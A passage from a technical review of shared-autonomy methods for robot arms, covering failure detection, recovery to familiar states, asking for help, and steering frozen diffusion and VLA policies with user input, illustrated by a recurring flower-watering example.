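Even a change of mind can cause trouble if the designers did not allow for it in training. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020), simulated users first moved the robot towards the wrong coffee cup. Once the robot assigned a high probability to that goal, they could no longer steer it to the right one. The researchers solved the problem by adding a term to the training objective that kept other goals reachable.

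Some systems need less foresight because they keep learning after deployment. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a user who wants to open a drawer when the robot's only known goals are a notepad and a roll of tape. A standard goal-predicting robot pulled towards the notepad, against the user's commands, and got stuck. In a later version of this work, *SARI* (2022), the robot learned to help with new tasks, including opening a drawer, over three to six repetitions. The system in *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (2024) cut the average time to pour cereal from 92.1 to 47.9 seconds after three trials. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) comes closer to removing ACORD's limitation, because users can speak or write corrections that change which features of its behaviour the robot considers. All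 of these methods need the user to repeat the task or correct the robot, so they help less when the user has to succeed the first time.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to suggest new goals during the task. Once the robot has picked up a sponge, for example, the model might add "clean the plate" to the list. In a study with 12 people, this reduced the time they spent controlling the arm compared with existing shared-autonomy methods. Given a description of a cup of water above a flower bed, the model could plausibly suggest watering the flowers. If the person's commands match none of its suggestions, the system gives them full control, which prevents the deadlock at the drawer but also removes the help. The owner at the flower bed would then have to move the arm and tilt the cup at the same time, whereas IODA would keep the arm moving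 without having to identify the task.

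## Detecting unfamiliar states and returning to known ones

ACORD and the residual copilot rely on designers to foresee what users will do. Other systems monitor the policy for problems as it runs, then move the robot back to a familiar state or call a person. Most of them are meant to keep the robot on the task the policy learned, so they can work against a user who has deliberately moved the robot out of familiar states.

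### Moving the robot back

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues described an early form of physical recovery in *Back to the Manifold* (2022). Their robot learned from demonstrations to pick up a small plastic cylinder and drop it into a larger one, using only camera images. They added a second rule that moves the gripper towards positions that were common in the demonstrations.

It is hard to tell from raw images which way to move, so they first trained an encoder E that turns each image into a point in space. If the robot makes a movement a and the image changes from s to s′, training pushes the encoder towards

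E(s′) = E(s) + a.

When the gripper moves 2 cm to the left, its point should also move 2 cm to the left. A second network estimates ρ, the density of the demonstrations around each point, as a sum of bell-shaped curves. Its estimate depends on where the object started and whether the gripper is open or closed. The recovery motion is

π_R(s) = η∇ρ(E(s)),

where ∇ρ points in the direction in which the density rises fastest and η sets the size of the movement. Because movements of the point match movements of the gripper, the robot can execute this direction as it stands. If the demonstrations passed to the left of the gripper, the gripper moves left.

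The robot blends the two rules by executing wπ(s) + (1 − w)π_R(s), where w = 1/(1 + exp(−(ρ + 2)/0.5)) is the policy's share. These settings make sense only if ρ here is the logarithm of the density, because a density is never negative and w would otherwise never fall below 98%. With the logarithm, the two rules have equal weight at ρ = −2, and the policy's share drops to 12% at ρ = −3.

| Test | Policy alone | With recovery |
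|---|---|---|
| Pick up the object, then drop it in the target | 25% picked up, 25% dropped in | 70%, 55% |
| Same task, after someone moved the gripper in a random direction | 30%, 10% | 100%, 70% |
| Same task, trained on actions recorded one step out of time | 0%, 0% | 70%, 50% |
| Push the object to the target | 20% | 25% |

The test in the second row most closely resembles a user's override, and recovery helped a lot there. The pushing result is much weaker, and would mean one extra success if that test also had 20 trials.

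In these trials the person let go of the gripper and wanted the robot to finish the original task. The owner at the flower bed wants to keep the cup tilted and pour along the bed. An imagined state changes only the policy's input and leaves the cup tilted, whereas physical recovery would turn the cup upright and end the pour. Reichlin and colleagues' robot moved its gripper without rotating it, but they suggest adding rotation as an extension. If a cup-carrying robot could also rotate its gripper to recover, w would fall to 0.12 as the owner tilted the cup, and the policy's speed along the bed would drop from 0.6 to 0.07. Most of the recovery motion would be turning the wrist back, which the owner's command overwrites. The arm would almost stop and pour over one flower, as it did without any recovery.

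Newer systems return to specific moments in the task. In *Rewind-IL*, Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to pick safe checkpoints from demonstration videos, such as the moment just after a grasp. When a detector raises an alarm, the arm goes back to the latest suitable checkpoint and tries again. In tests on six two-armed tasks, an operator nudged objects or reopened drawers until part of the task failed. The robot still completed 76.7% of these runs, compared with 18.3% without the system. The experiment treats the operator as a disturbance, which is fair for a test of robustness, but someone who reopened a drawer to add something would see the robot back up and close it again.

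In *Back to the Familiar Future*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed the robot's goal rather than its position. Before the robot moves, a frozen VLA model generates a series of images of the task going well. After a disturbance, a small trained network picks one of these images as the goal, while the policy still receives the real camera image. In simulated tasks with deliberate disturbances, success rose from 56.3% to 74.0% when the system was given the time of the disturbance, and to 64.4% when it had to detect the disturbance itself. Picking the image most similar to the current view worked less well, which is a reason for caution about any method that relies on the nearest familiar state. All the goal images come from the original task, so a robot carrying a cup would still try to deliver it upright.

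### Comparing a run with the demonstrations

In *ARMADA*, Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025) used a detector called FLOAT to let people supervise several robots without watching them all. FLOAT compares the whole run so far with every demonstration. The policy's image encoder turns each camera view into an embedding, a list of numbers that the policy uses to choose its actions. FLOAT then matches the embeddings from the run to those from each demonstration by optimal transport, which spreads the weight of each moment in the run over the moments in the demonstration to minimise the total mismatch. The FLOAT index is the mismatch with the closest demonstration.

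In an invented example, a run and a demonstration have two moments each. Each pair of matching moments carries half the weight, so if the pairs differ by 0.1 and 0.2, the index is 0.15. If the cup is tilted at the run's second moment, and that moment differs by 0.9 from both moments in the demonstration, the index rises to 0.5.

Yu and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and set the threshold at a high percentile of the index in the successful runs, adjusting the percentile after each miss or false alarm. They then froze the threshold for 30 test runs. The rule as printed raises the threshold after a miss, which would make further misses more likely, so anyone who reimplements it should check the direction of the adjustment.

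Across four tasks on a real arm, FLOAT averaged nearly 95% accuracy, which Yu and colleagues report as over 20% better than STAC, the best earlier detector they tested. Accuracy here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. STAC detects erratic behaviour by checking whether the policy's successive plans agree. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes the monitor STAC comes from, Sentinel, which also uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing. FLOAT's accuracy varied by task. In a separate comparison, it scored 94.5% on pouring marbles but 80.2% on hanging up a mug.

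When FLOAT raises an alarm, the robot joins a queue, and the next free operator takes the earliest request. The robot can also rewind to the last moment when its index was at most a fifth of the current value, while the person puts the objects back. The human corrections become training data. With three robots folding towels at once, the system collected more than twice as many corrections in the same time as with one. After two rounds of retraining, the share of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for an earlier method that needs a person to watch throughout.

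Whether the detector treats a tilted cup as unfamiliar depends on the demonstrations. Those for the marble task included pouring, so tilting was normal. If a policy had learned only from demonstrations of carrying a level cup, the same tilt would raise the index. The robot might then rewind to a level cup and wait for the owner to put the water back. Pouring slowly could make a false alarm more likely, since FLOAT also gave one when a robot took unusually long to grasp a mug. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector does not naturally extend to new tasks.

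### Leaving the decision to the operator

In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) had an operator watch the robot and decide when to intervene, without an automatic signal. The operator takes over by holding down a trigger on a virtual-reality controller and returns control to the policy by releasing it. The system saves the correction, along with the observations just before it, for later training.

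The policy does not change until that retraining, so its behaviour after the handover depends on where the operator leaves the robot. Operators in this study guided the robot back to a state they considered desirable before returning control. If an owner let go with the cup still tilted, the policy would resume from a state that its demonstrations may never have covered.

Adding corrections to the training data improved the policy more than adding the same number of full demonstrations. A policy trained on 20 full demonstrations and 20 corrections moved 35.4 g of rice in 45 seconds, while one trained on 40 full demonstrations moved 19.8 g. With 20 demonstrations and 40 corrections, the policy moved 49.2 g, compared with 41.0 g for 60 full demonstrations, even though its training recordings were 46% shorter in total. If the owner poured during a takeover, that pour would also become training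 data. This could make pouring familiar to the policy, but the recording would not include the owner's reason for tilting the cup, so the retrained robot might start pouring on ordinary deliveries.

Moletta and colleagues did examine a possible automatic signal afterwards, using the rice recordings. The Mahalanobis distance of an embedding x from the training data is

d = √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)),

where μ is the average training embedding and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. For a single number, this is the distance from the average in standard deviations.

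In one trial, the weakest policy moved the spoon outside the target bowl and got stuck, and its embedding's distance from the training data peaked at about 160. For two better policies, the distance started at around 40 and stayed well below that peak for most of the trial, but it jumped near the end, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Zheng and colleagues tested a similar distance as a live alarm on one type of policy. On average, the alarm caught 81% of failed runs but also went off in 65% of successful ones, because harmless changes can also move the embedding away from the training data.

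### What each kind of error costs

A detector's accuracy depends heavily on its alarm threshold. The detector in *Rewind-IL* compares each new action chunk with the plan from one step earlier and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. When Zheng and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the moments in successful runs exceeded it, accuracy was 51%, about as good as guessing. When they allowed only 0.1%, accuracy was 95%. A single moment above the threshold flags the whole run, and a run has many moments. The monitor in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reduces this problem by waiting for three consecutive camera frames above its threshold.

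A stricter threshold does not solve the owner's problem. Suppose the robot runs for 1,000 control steps at ten steps per second. It carries the cup normally for 700 steps, the owner pours successfully for 200, and the cup is caught on a flowerpot for 100.

| | Steps | Alarms at a low threshold | Alarms at a high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary carrying | 700 | 7 | 0 |
| Deliberate pouring | 200 | 180 | 40 |
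| Caught on a flowerpot | 100 | 95 | 60 |
| **False alarms** | | **187** | **40** |
| **Misses** | | **5** | **40** |

In a test with only ordinary carrying, the low threshold would have a false-alarm rate of 1%, but while the owner pours, the rate is 90%. If every alarm makes the robot level the cup, the owner loses 18 of the 20 seconds of pouring, and water already on the path can't be put back in the cup. An alarm that only calls for help is less disruptive because the owner is already there, but they may learn to ignore it. The high threshold interrupts only 4 seconds of pouring, but it gives no warning for 4 of the 10 seconds in which the arm pushes against the pot. The owner may be watching the water at the time and assume from the lack of an alarm that nothing is wrong.

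Ignoring the wrist angle while the owner controls it would help here, as with IODA's search for a similar state. This is harder with image embeddings, because tilting a cup can change many of the numbers in the embedding.

False alarms can be expensive even when nobody is sharing control. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when it pays to stop a simulated robot and restart its task. They counted each reset as costing 1 and a typical successful run as costing 0.1. One monitor, which checked whether the arm was still moving, caught 87.9% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping then saved 87 steps, worth about 0.09, whereas a false alarm cost about 1.24 because the robot had to reset and begin again. With 13.7% of runs failing, the highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor would break even was

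(0.137/0.863) × 0.879 × (0.09/1.24) ≈ 1%.

Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would be worthwhile only if it raised false alarms in at most 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. The actual rate was 7.25%. Using a short scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the overhead to between a third and a thirteenth of what it was with a reset, but still no monitor clearly beat leaving the robot alone in the two main tests. All the failures in these simulations were timeouts. Catching a failure would be far more valuable if it prevented a broken glass or a burn.

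### Deciding when to ask

An alarm gives little information about what kind of help the robot needs. The policy may be able to do the task but lack a clear instruction, or it may have a clear instruction but no suitable action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates these cases with a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS).

UPS samples ten action sequences from a diffusion policy. A world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes. UPS merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above". A second vision-language model, the verifier, then gives each option a probability of matching the user's instruction.

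Such models are often overconfident, so UPS first prompts the verifier to list what the user might mean and how likely each meaning is. It then scores the options under each meaning and combines the results, instead of simply taking the top answer. For example, a request to use the hole on "my dominant-hand side" doesn't specify whether the user is left-handed.

Conformal prediction sets the cut-off for these probabilities, using past cases with known answers to control how often a set of options omits a correct one. Yuan and colleagues collected 80 pairs of a starting scene and an instruction, half of them ambiguous, and labelled the correct options. Each case's score is 1 minus the lowest probability the verifier gave any correct option during the task. For a target of keeping every correct option in 85% of cases, the cut-off is the 69th smallest of the 80 scores, since 81 × 0.85 rounds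 up to 69. If that score were 0.8, UPS would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

With that cut-off, an invented cup-carrying robot might respond as follows:

| Instruction | Left table | Right table | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take it to the left table" | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Carry it there |
| "Take it to a table" | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 | Ask which table |
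| "Water the flowers" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 | Ask the person to take over |

In the last case, the robot detects before it moves that it has no suitable option, so at least it does not stop halfway along the bed. After an intervention, UPS trains a small additional policy on the person's corrections and then recalibrates the verifier.

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. When a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, the policy alone succeeded 35% of the time on both kinds of instruction. An earlier method with an uncalibrated verifier reached 80% on clear instructions but 50% on ambiguous ones. UPS reached 85% on clear instructions and 65% on ambiguous ones by asking questions, and 90% and 80% after also learning from interventions.

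It also needed less physical help. The intervention rate is the number of steps with human input divided by the length of the run, and each question counts as one step.

| Task | UPS | Person decides when to intervene | Robot asks when several copies of its policy disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup into a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block into a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Simulated nut onto a peg | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

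On the block task, UPS was barely better than leaving the decision to a person. Counting a question as a single step also favours UPS, although answering a question is certainly easier than guiding an arm. The 85% guarantee assumes that new requests resemble the calibration cases and that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct. A request to water flowers may violate both assumptions if neither the calibration cases nor the world model's training data included anything similar.

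### The policy's limits and the user's surprise

UPS asks what the user wants, but none of the detectors in this section measures what the user expects the robot to do. They compare the current run with demonstrations or successful runs, check whether the policy's plans are consistent, or check whether an action suits the instruction. Like the value estimates for agents that take over mid-task, they mainly assess whether the robot will succeed.

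A policy that has learned to stand still whenever the cup tilts could produce the same plan at every step, so it would pass a consistency check even though it would surprise a first-time user. After a month of watering, the owner would know what the robot does with a tilted cup, but the embedding of that state would be as far from the demonstrations as on the first day. The Deep SVDD detector in IODA comes closer to measuring the user's experience, because its data represent the runs that the user has watched.

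Researchers can measure surprise more directly by asking people about it, either after a trial, as in the flower study, or beforehand. In the survey from *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants rate the statement "I will be surprised if the robot fails" before they see an attempt.

The best time for a robot to call for help may also differ from when the user expects it to call. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged robot as it explored, while also checking images of objects it had found. One system raised an alert whenever the robot got stuck or stopped covering new ground. The other had learned when human help was likely to be useful. The learned system gave fewer alerts per ten-minute session (10.7 against 17.0), and participants reported a lower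 workload with it, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the two. Participants mostly decided when to step in from visible signs, such as the robot slowing down or stopping. Simple alerts tied to those signs may be easier to anticipate, much as participants in the flower study worked out the STOP rule by watching the arm halt.

Before the owner tilts the cup, a program could give the frozen policy a hypothetical state with the wrist already turned and check whether the policy's next action still moves the arm along the bed. If it doesn't, the program could warn the owner.

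## Steering a diffusion policy with points, sketches and nudges

A person who sees that a robot is about to do the wrong thing can steer it by indicating what they want, while the policy still generates the motion. In *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared six ways of responding to such input with a frozen policy, in a framework they call ITPS. The methods that followed the user most closely often made the robot collide with things or miss its grasp. Stochastic sampling best balanced following the user with avoiding these failures.

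Half of the methods change how a diffusion policy turns random noise into an action chunk, which here is a plan listing positions for the robot to move through. The policy can remove the noise because its network learned to predict the noise added to demonstrations. Because the starting noise is random, the policy can produce different plans for the same scene. With two bowls on a table, some plans go to the left bowl and others to the right, so the user can choose between them.

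### Scoring a plan against the user's input

ITPS scores how well a plan τ = (s₁, …, s_T) matches the user's input z. A lower score ξ(τ, z) means a better match.

- For a **point**, the user clicks on a camera image, and a depth camera converts the pixel into a position in space. The score is the average distance between the plan and that position, (1/T) Σ‖sₜ − z‖.
- For a **sketch**, the user draws a path, and the system resamples it to have as many positions as the plan. The score is Σ‖sₜ − zₜ‖, which compares the two paths position by position.
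- For a **nudge**, the user pushes the arm by hand. The score is 0 if the first k positions of the plan match the push exactly, and infinite otherwise.

The point score is the average distance between a plan's positions and the point the user clicked. If a plan's four positions are 30, 20, 10 and 0 cm from a clicked bowl, it scores 15 cm, while a plan that stays 40 cm away scores 40 cm. Because the score averages over the whole plan, it favours going to the point early and staying there. It therefore works better for choosing a bowl than for making the robot pass over a particular flower on its way.

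Point and sketch scores also depend only on positions, so the owner at the flower bed could draw a route for the cup but could not use these scores to ask for a tilt.

Wang and colleagues measure how closely the robot follows the user's input (alignment) and how often it avoids collisions and completes its actions properly (constraint satisfaction). The user wants these constraints met without having to state them.

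### Six ways to use the input

Random sampling ignores the user and provides the baseline.

Output perturbation is a direct override in which the user's movement replaces the start of the plan and the policy generates the rest from wherever that leaves the robot. The start matches the user's wishes exactly, but the rest may not work because a push, like the handovers between Lan and colleagues' agents, can leave the robot in a state that the policy never trained on. The gripper may then fail to close around the bowl.

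With ranking, the robot generates a batch of plans and executes the one with the best score. This works like the selection rule in the earlier flower-bed example and has the same strengths and limits.

Biased initialisation adds noise to the user's point or sketch and starts denoising from the result instead of from pure noise. The plan starts near the input, but ordinary denoising can still move it away.

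Guided diffusion applies the score at every denoising step:

τᵢ₋₁ = αᵢ(τᵢ − γᵢ(ε + βᵢ∇ξ)) + σᵢη.

Here i is the noise level, ε is the noise that the policy's network predicts, and ∇ξ is the direction in which the score gets worse fastest. Subtracting ε makes the plan cleaner, and subtracting ∇ξ brings it closer to the user's input. The guide ratio βᵢ sets the strength of the user's influence, αᵢ and γᵢ are scaling constants, and σᵢη is a little fresh noise. Guided diffusion can find plans that the policy would rarely or never propose by itself. This is useful when the batch contains no suitable plan, but some of the plans it finds may not work.

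Stochastic sampling uses the same ingredients but repeats the guided step several times at each noise level.

### Adding and multiplying preferences

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of repetition in terms of two distributions. The policy's distribution p gives the probability of each plan, and q ∝ exp(−ξ) turns the user's score ξ into a preference. The product p × q is high only where a plan is both likely under the policy and close to the user's input, while the sum p + q is high where either is true. According to Wang and colleagues, stochastic sampling approximates the product and guided diffusion approximates the sum.

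In an invented one-dimensional example, a robot carries a cup past a flowerpot 30 cm wide. In training, it always passed 20 cm to the left or right of the pot's centre, with each side equally common. The user clicks 10 cm to the right of the centre, just inside the rim. Suppose their preference falls with distance from the click as exp(−distance/10 cm).

| Position relative to the pot's centre | Policy | User's preference | Sum (equal weights) | Product |
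|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm left | 50% | 2.6% | 26.3% | 11.9% |
| 10 cm left (hits the pot) | 0% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0% |
| Centre (hits the pot) | 0% | 19.2% | 9.6% | 0% |
| 10 cm right (hits the pot) | 0% | 52.1% | 26.0% | 0% |
| 20 cm right | 50% | 19.2% | 34.6% | 88.1% |

With the sum, the robot hits the pot 39% of the time, although the policy alone would never hit it. With the product, the robot never hits the pot and usually passes on the side the user clicked.

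Stronger guidance widens the difference. If the preference falls twice as fast with distance, as exp(−distance/5 cm), the sum hits the pot 45% of the time, while the product passes on the wrong side 2% of the time instead of 12%. A real network seldom gives a plan a probability of exactly zero, so strong enough guidance could push even the product into the pot.

Guided diffusion fails to produce the product, even though adding gradients normally corresponds to multiplying distributions: ∇log(pq) = ∇log p + ∇log q. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this failure to the noise. Each denoising step needs the gradient of the product after noise has blurred it, but guided diffusion adds the gradients of distributions that were blurred separately.

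In the flowerpot example, heavy noise blurs the policy's two routes into one broad peak centred on the pot. The policy's gradient then doesn't steer the plan away from the pot, and the user's gradient pulls the plan towards the click. The gap between the routes reappears only as the noise falls, when few steps remain to move the plan out of it.

Du and colleagues show that ordinary guided denoising does not sample the product, but the description of it as sampling a sum comes from Wang and colleagues. They plotted samples from a toy distribution and found that the samples spread out roughly like those from a sum. This description is better treated as an illustration of how guided diffusion goes wrong than as an exact result.

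### The stochastic sampling loop

Du and colleagues' remedy is to let the plan settle at each noise level before reducing the noise. ITPS applies it as follows:

1. Start with a plan made of pure noise, at the highest noise level.
2. Use the policy's network to predict the noise ε in the current plan.
3. Compute ∇ξ, the direction in which the plan would move away from the user's input fastest.
4. Use ε + β∇ξ to estimate a clean plan, then add noise to return it to the same level.
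5. Do steps 2 to 4 a total of M − 1 times. Then take one more guided step that moves the plan down to the next noise level.
6. Repeat from step 2 at each level until no noise remains, and execute the plan.

If M is 1, this is guided diffusion, and Wang and colleagues needed to change only four lines of code to turn one into the other.

Repeating the steps makes sampling slower. In the maze experiment below, M was 4 and the policy used 10 denoising levels, so its network ran 40 times per batch of plans instead of 10. Wang and colleagues consider this extra computation a limitation and hope to train a policy that responds to user input directly. In tests by Du and colleagues on simple two-dimensional data, repeating steps at each noise level gave better samples than ordinary denoising, which used the same total number of steps but spread them over more levels.

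### Following the user and avoiding failure

Wang and colleagues tested sketches in a simulated maze. They trained a diffusion policy on 4 million steps of collision-free movement around the maze, then chose 100 random starting places and gave the policy a sketch for each. Some of the sketches ran through walls. Each method produced 32 plans per sketch.

| Method | Distance from sketch, closest plan | Distance from sketch, average plan | Collisions |
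|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Output perturbation | 0.16 | 0.28 | 2% |
| Ranking | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Biased initialisation | 0.11 | 0.14 | 6% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

Stochastic sampling followed the sketches most closely without adding collisions. Output perturbation also looks fairly safe here, but the test was easy because the researchers used the early part of each sketch to find a position clear of the walls and restarted the policy there. When they did the same with an action chunking transformer, another type of policy, collisions rose from 16% to 35%. The safety of an override therefore depends on how well the policy handles unusual starting points. Ranking did not help the transformer either, because its plans were all very similar.

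The other two experiments tested whether users could choose what the robot did next. In a simulation, the policy had learned to stack four blocks in any order, and users drew sketches in virtual reality to show which block they wanted. In a physical toy kitchen, the policy had learned from 60 demonstrations of putting a bowl in a microwave and 60 of putting it in a sink. Users watched the robot start one action and tried to switch it to another by clicking on the camera image or pushing the arm. To satisfy the constraints, an action also had to make sense at that point, so putting the bowl in the microwave before opening the door counted as a failure.

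| Task and method | Did what the user wanted | Satisfied the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, ranking | 33% | 100% | 33% |
| Blocks, guided diffusion at every step | 86% | 15% | 15% |
| Blocks, guided diffusion in the first half only | 83% | 84% | 67% |
| Kitchen, random sampling | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Kitchen, guided diffusion | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Kitchen, stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
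| Kitchen, output perturbation (pushing the arm) | 89% | 37% | 30% |

The harm a plain override can do is clearest in the kitchen, where pushing the arm nearly always made the robot switch to the action the user wanted, but about two-thirds of those actions failed. Users got a successful result in 30% of trials, slightly less often than when nobody steered the robot. With stochastic sampling, fewer than a quarter of the wanted actions failed.

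Guided diffusion had almost no effect in the kitchen because Wang and colleagues used a guide ratio of only 5. Higher ratios made its plans incoherent, whereas stochastic sampling worked with a ratio of 100.

In the block task, turning guidance off halfway through denoising lowered alignment by 3 percentage points but raised constraint satisfaction from 15% to 84%. The early steps set the rough shape of the plan, including which block the robot goes to, and the later, unguided steps restore details that resemble the training data.

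The table for the blocks task has no results for stochastic sampling, but Wang and colleagues demonstrate it on their project page. Stochastic sampling also produces out-of-distribution plans when the user's sketch guides every step, but it stays closer to the training data if guidance stops early. The product is therefore only an approximation in practice, and the designer still has to choose how strong the guidance is and when it ends.

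### Getting the right result in an unexpected way

Wang and colleagues list a user study as future work. Their experiments measure whether the robot did what users asked, but not whether users could predict how it would move.

The robot's path can differ from the user's sketch even when the steering works. In one stacking example, the user drew a curved path to a block. The robot's plan followed the curve when guidance was applied at every step, but went straight to the same block, as the demonstrations had, when guidance was applied only in the first half. Both plans count as aligned. The straight path would bother someone who drew the curve to avoid a vase, but not someone who drew it at random.

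The flowerpot example has the same problem. Even the product sends the cup around the wrong side of the pot 12% of the time, on a route 30 cm from where the user clicked. That route is safe and normal for the policy, but the user had good reason to expect the other one.

In the stacking experiment, users saw the policy's own plans before they drew a sketch, so they knew which blocks it was likely to pick up. It might help to show them the steered plan too before the robot moves, so they could reject a route they had not expected. A study could compare how well people predict the robot's path with and without this preview.

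### Steering towards rare behaviour

Under the product, a plan that the policy would never make has zero probability, however much the user wants it. If all of the cup-carrying robot's plans keep the cup upright, even perfect stochastic sampling will never find one that pours. Several newer systems test how far steering can go before it reaches this limit.

*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) lets users specify an outcome instead of a path. A separate network predicts how the scene will look after an action, and the method compares this prediction with pictures of outcomes the user wants or wants to avoid. The comparison provides the gradient that steers the policy through ITPS's stochastic sampling. In a simulation with drawers, doors, buttons and switches, the robot did what the user wanted in 70% of trials on average, about nine times as often as without steering.

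DynaGuide can also bring out rare behaviour. Du and Song removed 99% of the examples of turning on a switch from the policy's training data, and the steered policy still turned it on in 40% of trials. Ranking a batch of the policy's proposals did worse. Du and Song used batches of five, and an action that the policy proposes 1% of the time will appear in only about 5% of such batches. The prediction network was still trained on all its data, so it could predict which actions would lead to the switch. The policy had also seen a few examples, so the skill was not entirely new to it.

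Du and Song took a real arm whose policy had learned only to put cups on saucers, and steered it towards a computer mouse. It reached for the mouse twice as often as before. They counted an attempted grasp as a success because they did not expect this policy to be able to pick the mouse up.

Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) found a similar boundary in *VG-Steer*. Their system records how the distances between the gripper and nearby objects change during one successful run, then steers the policy to reproduce those changes in a new scene. They tested it with a version of π0.5 trained on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag. They placed the cable at increasing distances from its training positions, measured in standard deviations (σ) of those positions.

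| Cable position | Without steering | With VG-Steer |
|---|---|---|
| Within 2σ | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5σ | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| Beyond 4.5σ | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Steering helped only in the middle band, where the policy already succeeded some of the time. The twelve trials rule out a large benefit further away, but not a small one.

In another test, the researchers placed a cable, a banana and a spoon together and named one of them. With steering, the arm reached for the named object in 96% of trials, up from 54%, but the robot put it in the bag in only 63%. Most of the remaining failures were missed grasps and dropped objects. Bucker and colleagues conclude that steering changes which actions a policy chooses from those it can already perform, but does not supply a missing skill. They also warn that strong steering can disrupt delicate movements such as grasping, even when the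 policy could have performed them without steering.

Results with larger sets of tasks agree. In *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to give rough directions to π0.5 on 42 simulated tasks that it almost never completed alone. Ranking improved 3 tasks by at least 10 percentage points, a form of biased initialisation improved 4 by that much, and their own method improved 11 of the 42. Their method runs the policy's flow backwards from a rough movement to find the starting noise that would produce it, then runs the flow forwards again. In practice, this turns the rough movement into a similar one that the policy would normally make.

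### Adding a skill that the policy lacks

Two other papers on steering frozen policies, *LoRN* (2026) and *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), also state that their methods cannot create a missing skill. *Beyond Action Residuals* gives the example of flattening a bent banknote before inserting it into a slot. A policy that has never learned to flatten the banknote needs demonstrations and further training first.

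But the large policy itself can stay frozen. In *Proxy Policy Steering*, Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) train one small network to imitate the large policy, then train a copy of that network on 50 demonstrations of a new task. The difference between the two networks' outputs reflects how the demonstrations change the behaviour, so adding it to each step of the large policy's action generation steers that policy towards the new task. Across 12 tasks, including four real-world tasks that π0.5 had never completed, this raised π0.5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. The new skill comes from the demonstrations, while the large policy contributes general abilities such as recovering from a failed grasp.

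*RoboPrompt* goes beyond the policy's usual actions in a different way. A separate model, trained on 500 recordings of varied movements, turns the user's point, line or direction into a draft motion. The main policy then refines the draft, lightly at first and more heavily with each new action chunk, so control gradually returns to the policy. With three policies, the robot moved as the user had indicated after at least 97% of interventions, but on average it got only 52% to 90% of the way through its tasks, depending on the policy and the task. The draft can take the robot somewhere the policy would not have gone, but the policy then has to continue from there, as it does after a push.

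At the flower bed, the owner might draw a line for the cup to follow and turn the wrist by joystick. This would work if the policy could make suitable plans while its camera showed a tilted cup. If the policy had only learned to stop when the cup tilted, ITPS would have no moving plan to select. The manufacturer could add one with 50 demonstrations of pouring, but it would first have to foresee the need, as with ACORD's sliders.

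## Putting user commands inside a model's action generation

Points and sketches take time to draw, but a person can press a key or push a joystick at any moment while the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues average such commands with the action a VLA model has already generated (see the next section). Two systems from June 2026 insert the command earlier, while a frozen VLA model is still generating its action, and the model fills in the rest of the action around the command. These are Token Steering (Chan and Kao, *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*) and Assistron (Song, Fu and colleagues, *Assistron*). With either system, a command in one direction can also change parts of the motion that the person did not command.

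### Action tokens that start with the overall motion

An autoregressive VLA model generates actions the way a language model generates text, one token at a time, with each token depending on the earlier ones. Many such models give every action dimension at every time step its own token, usually one of 256 values. According to *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025), this works badly for fast control because neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a model can do well in training just by copying the last token.

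Their tokens describe the shape of the whole action chunk instead:

1. Scale each action dimension so that nearly all its training values lie between −1 and 1.
2. Rewrite each dimension's sequence of values as a sum of cosine waves, using a discrete cosine transform.
3. Multiply the size of each wave by 10 and round it, which turns most of the small ones into zeros.
4. List the results in order of frequency, starting with the lowest frequency of every dimension.
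5. Merge numbers that often occur together into single tokens.

For a dimension with values A₀ to A_{H−1}, the coefficient for frequency k is

Σ Aₜ cos(πk(t + ½)/H).

If a joint turns at a steady 0.5 for ten steps, its first coefficient is 5 and the others are 0. If it speeds up evenly from 0 to 0.9, the first two coefficients are 4.5 and about −2.0, and the rest are close to zero. The first tokens therefore set the average speed of the joints, and later tokens add finer changes. Pertsch and colleagues chose this order because the robot moved more reliably when the model predicted the overall shape of the motion first. Step 5 can merge numbers from several joints, so a token may not represent a single joint.

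### From a key press to a complete motion

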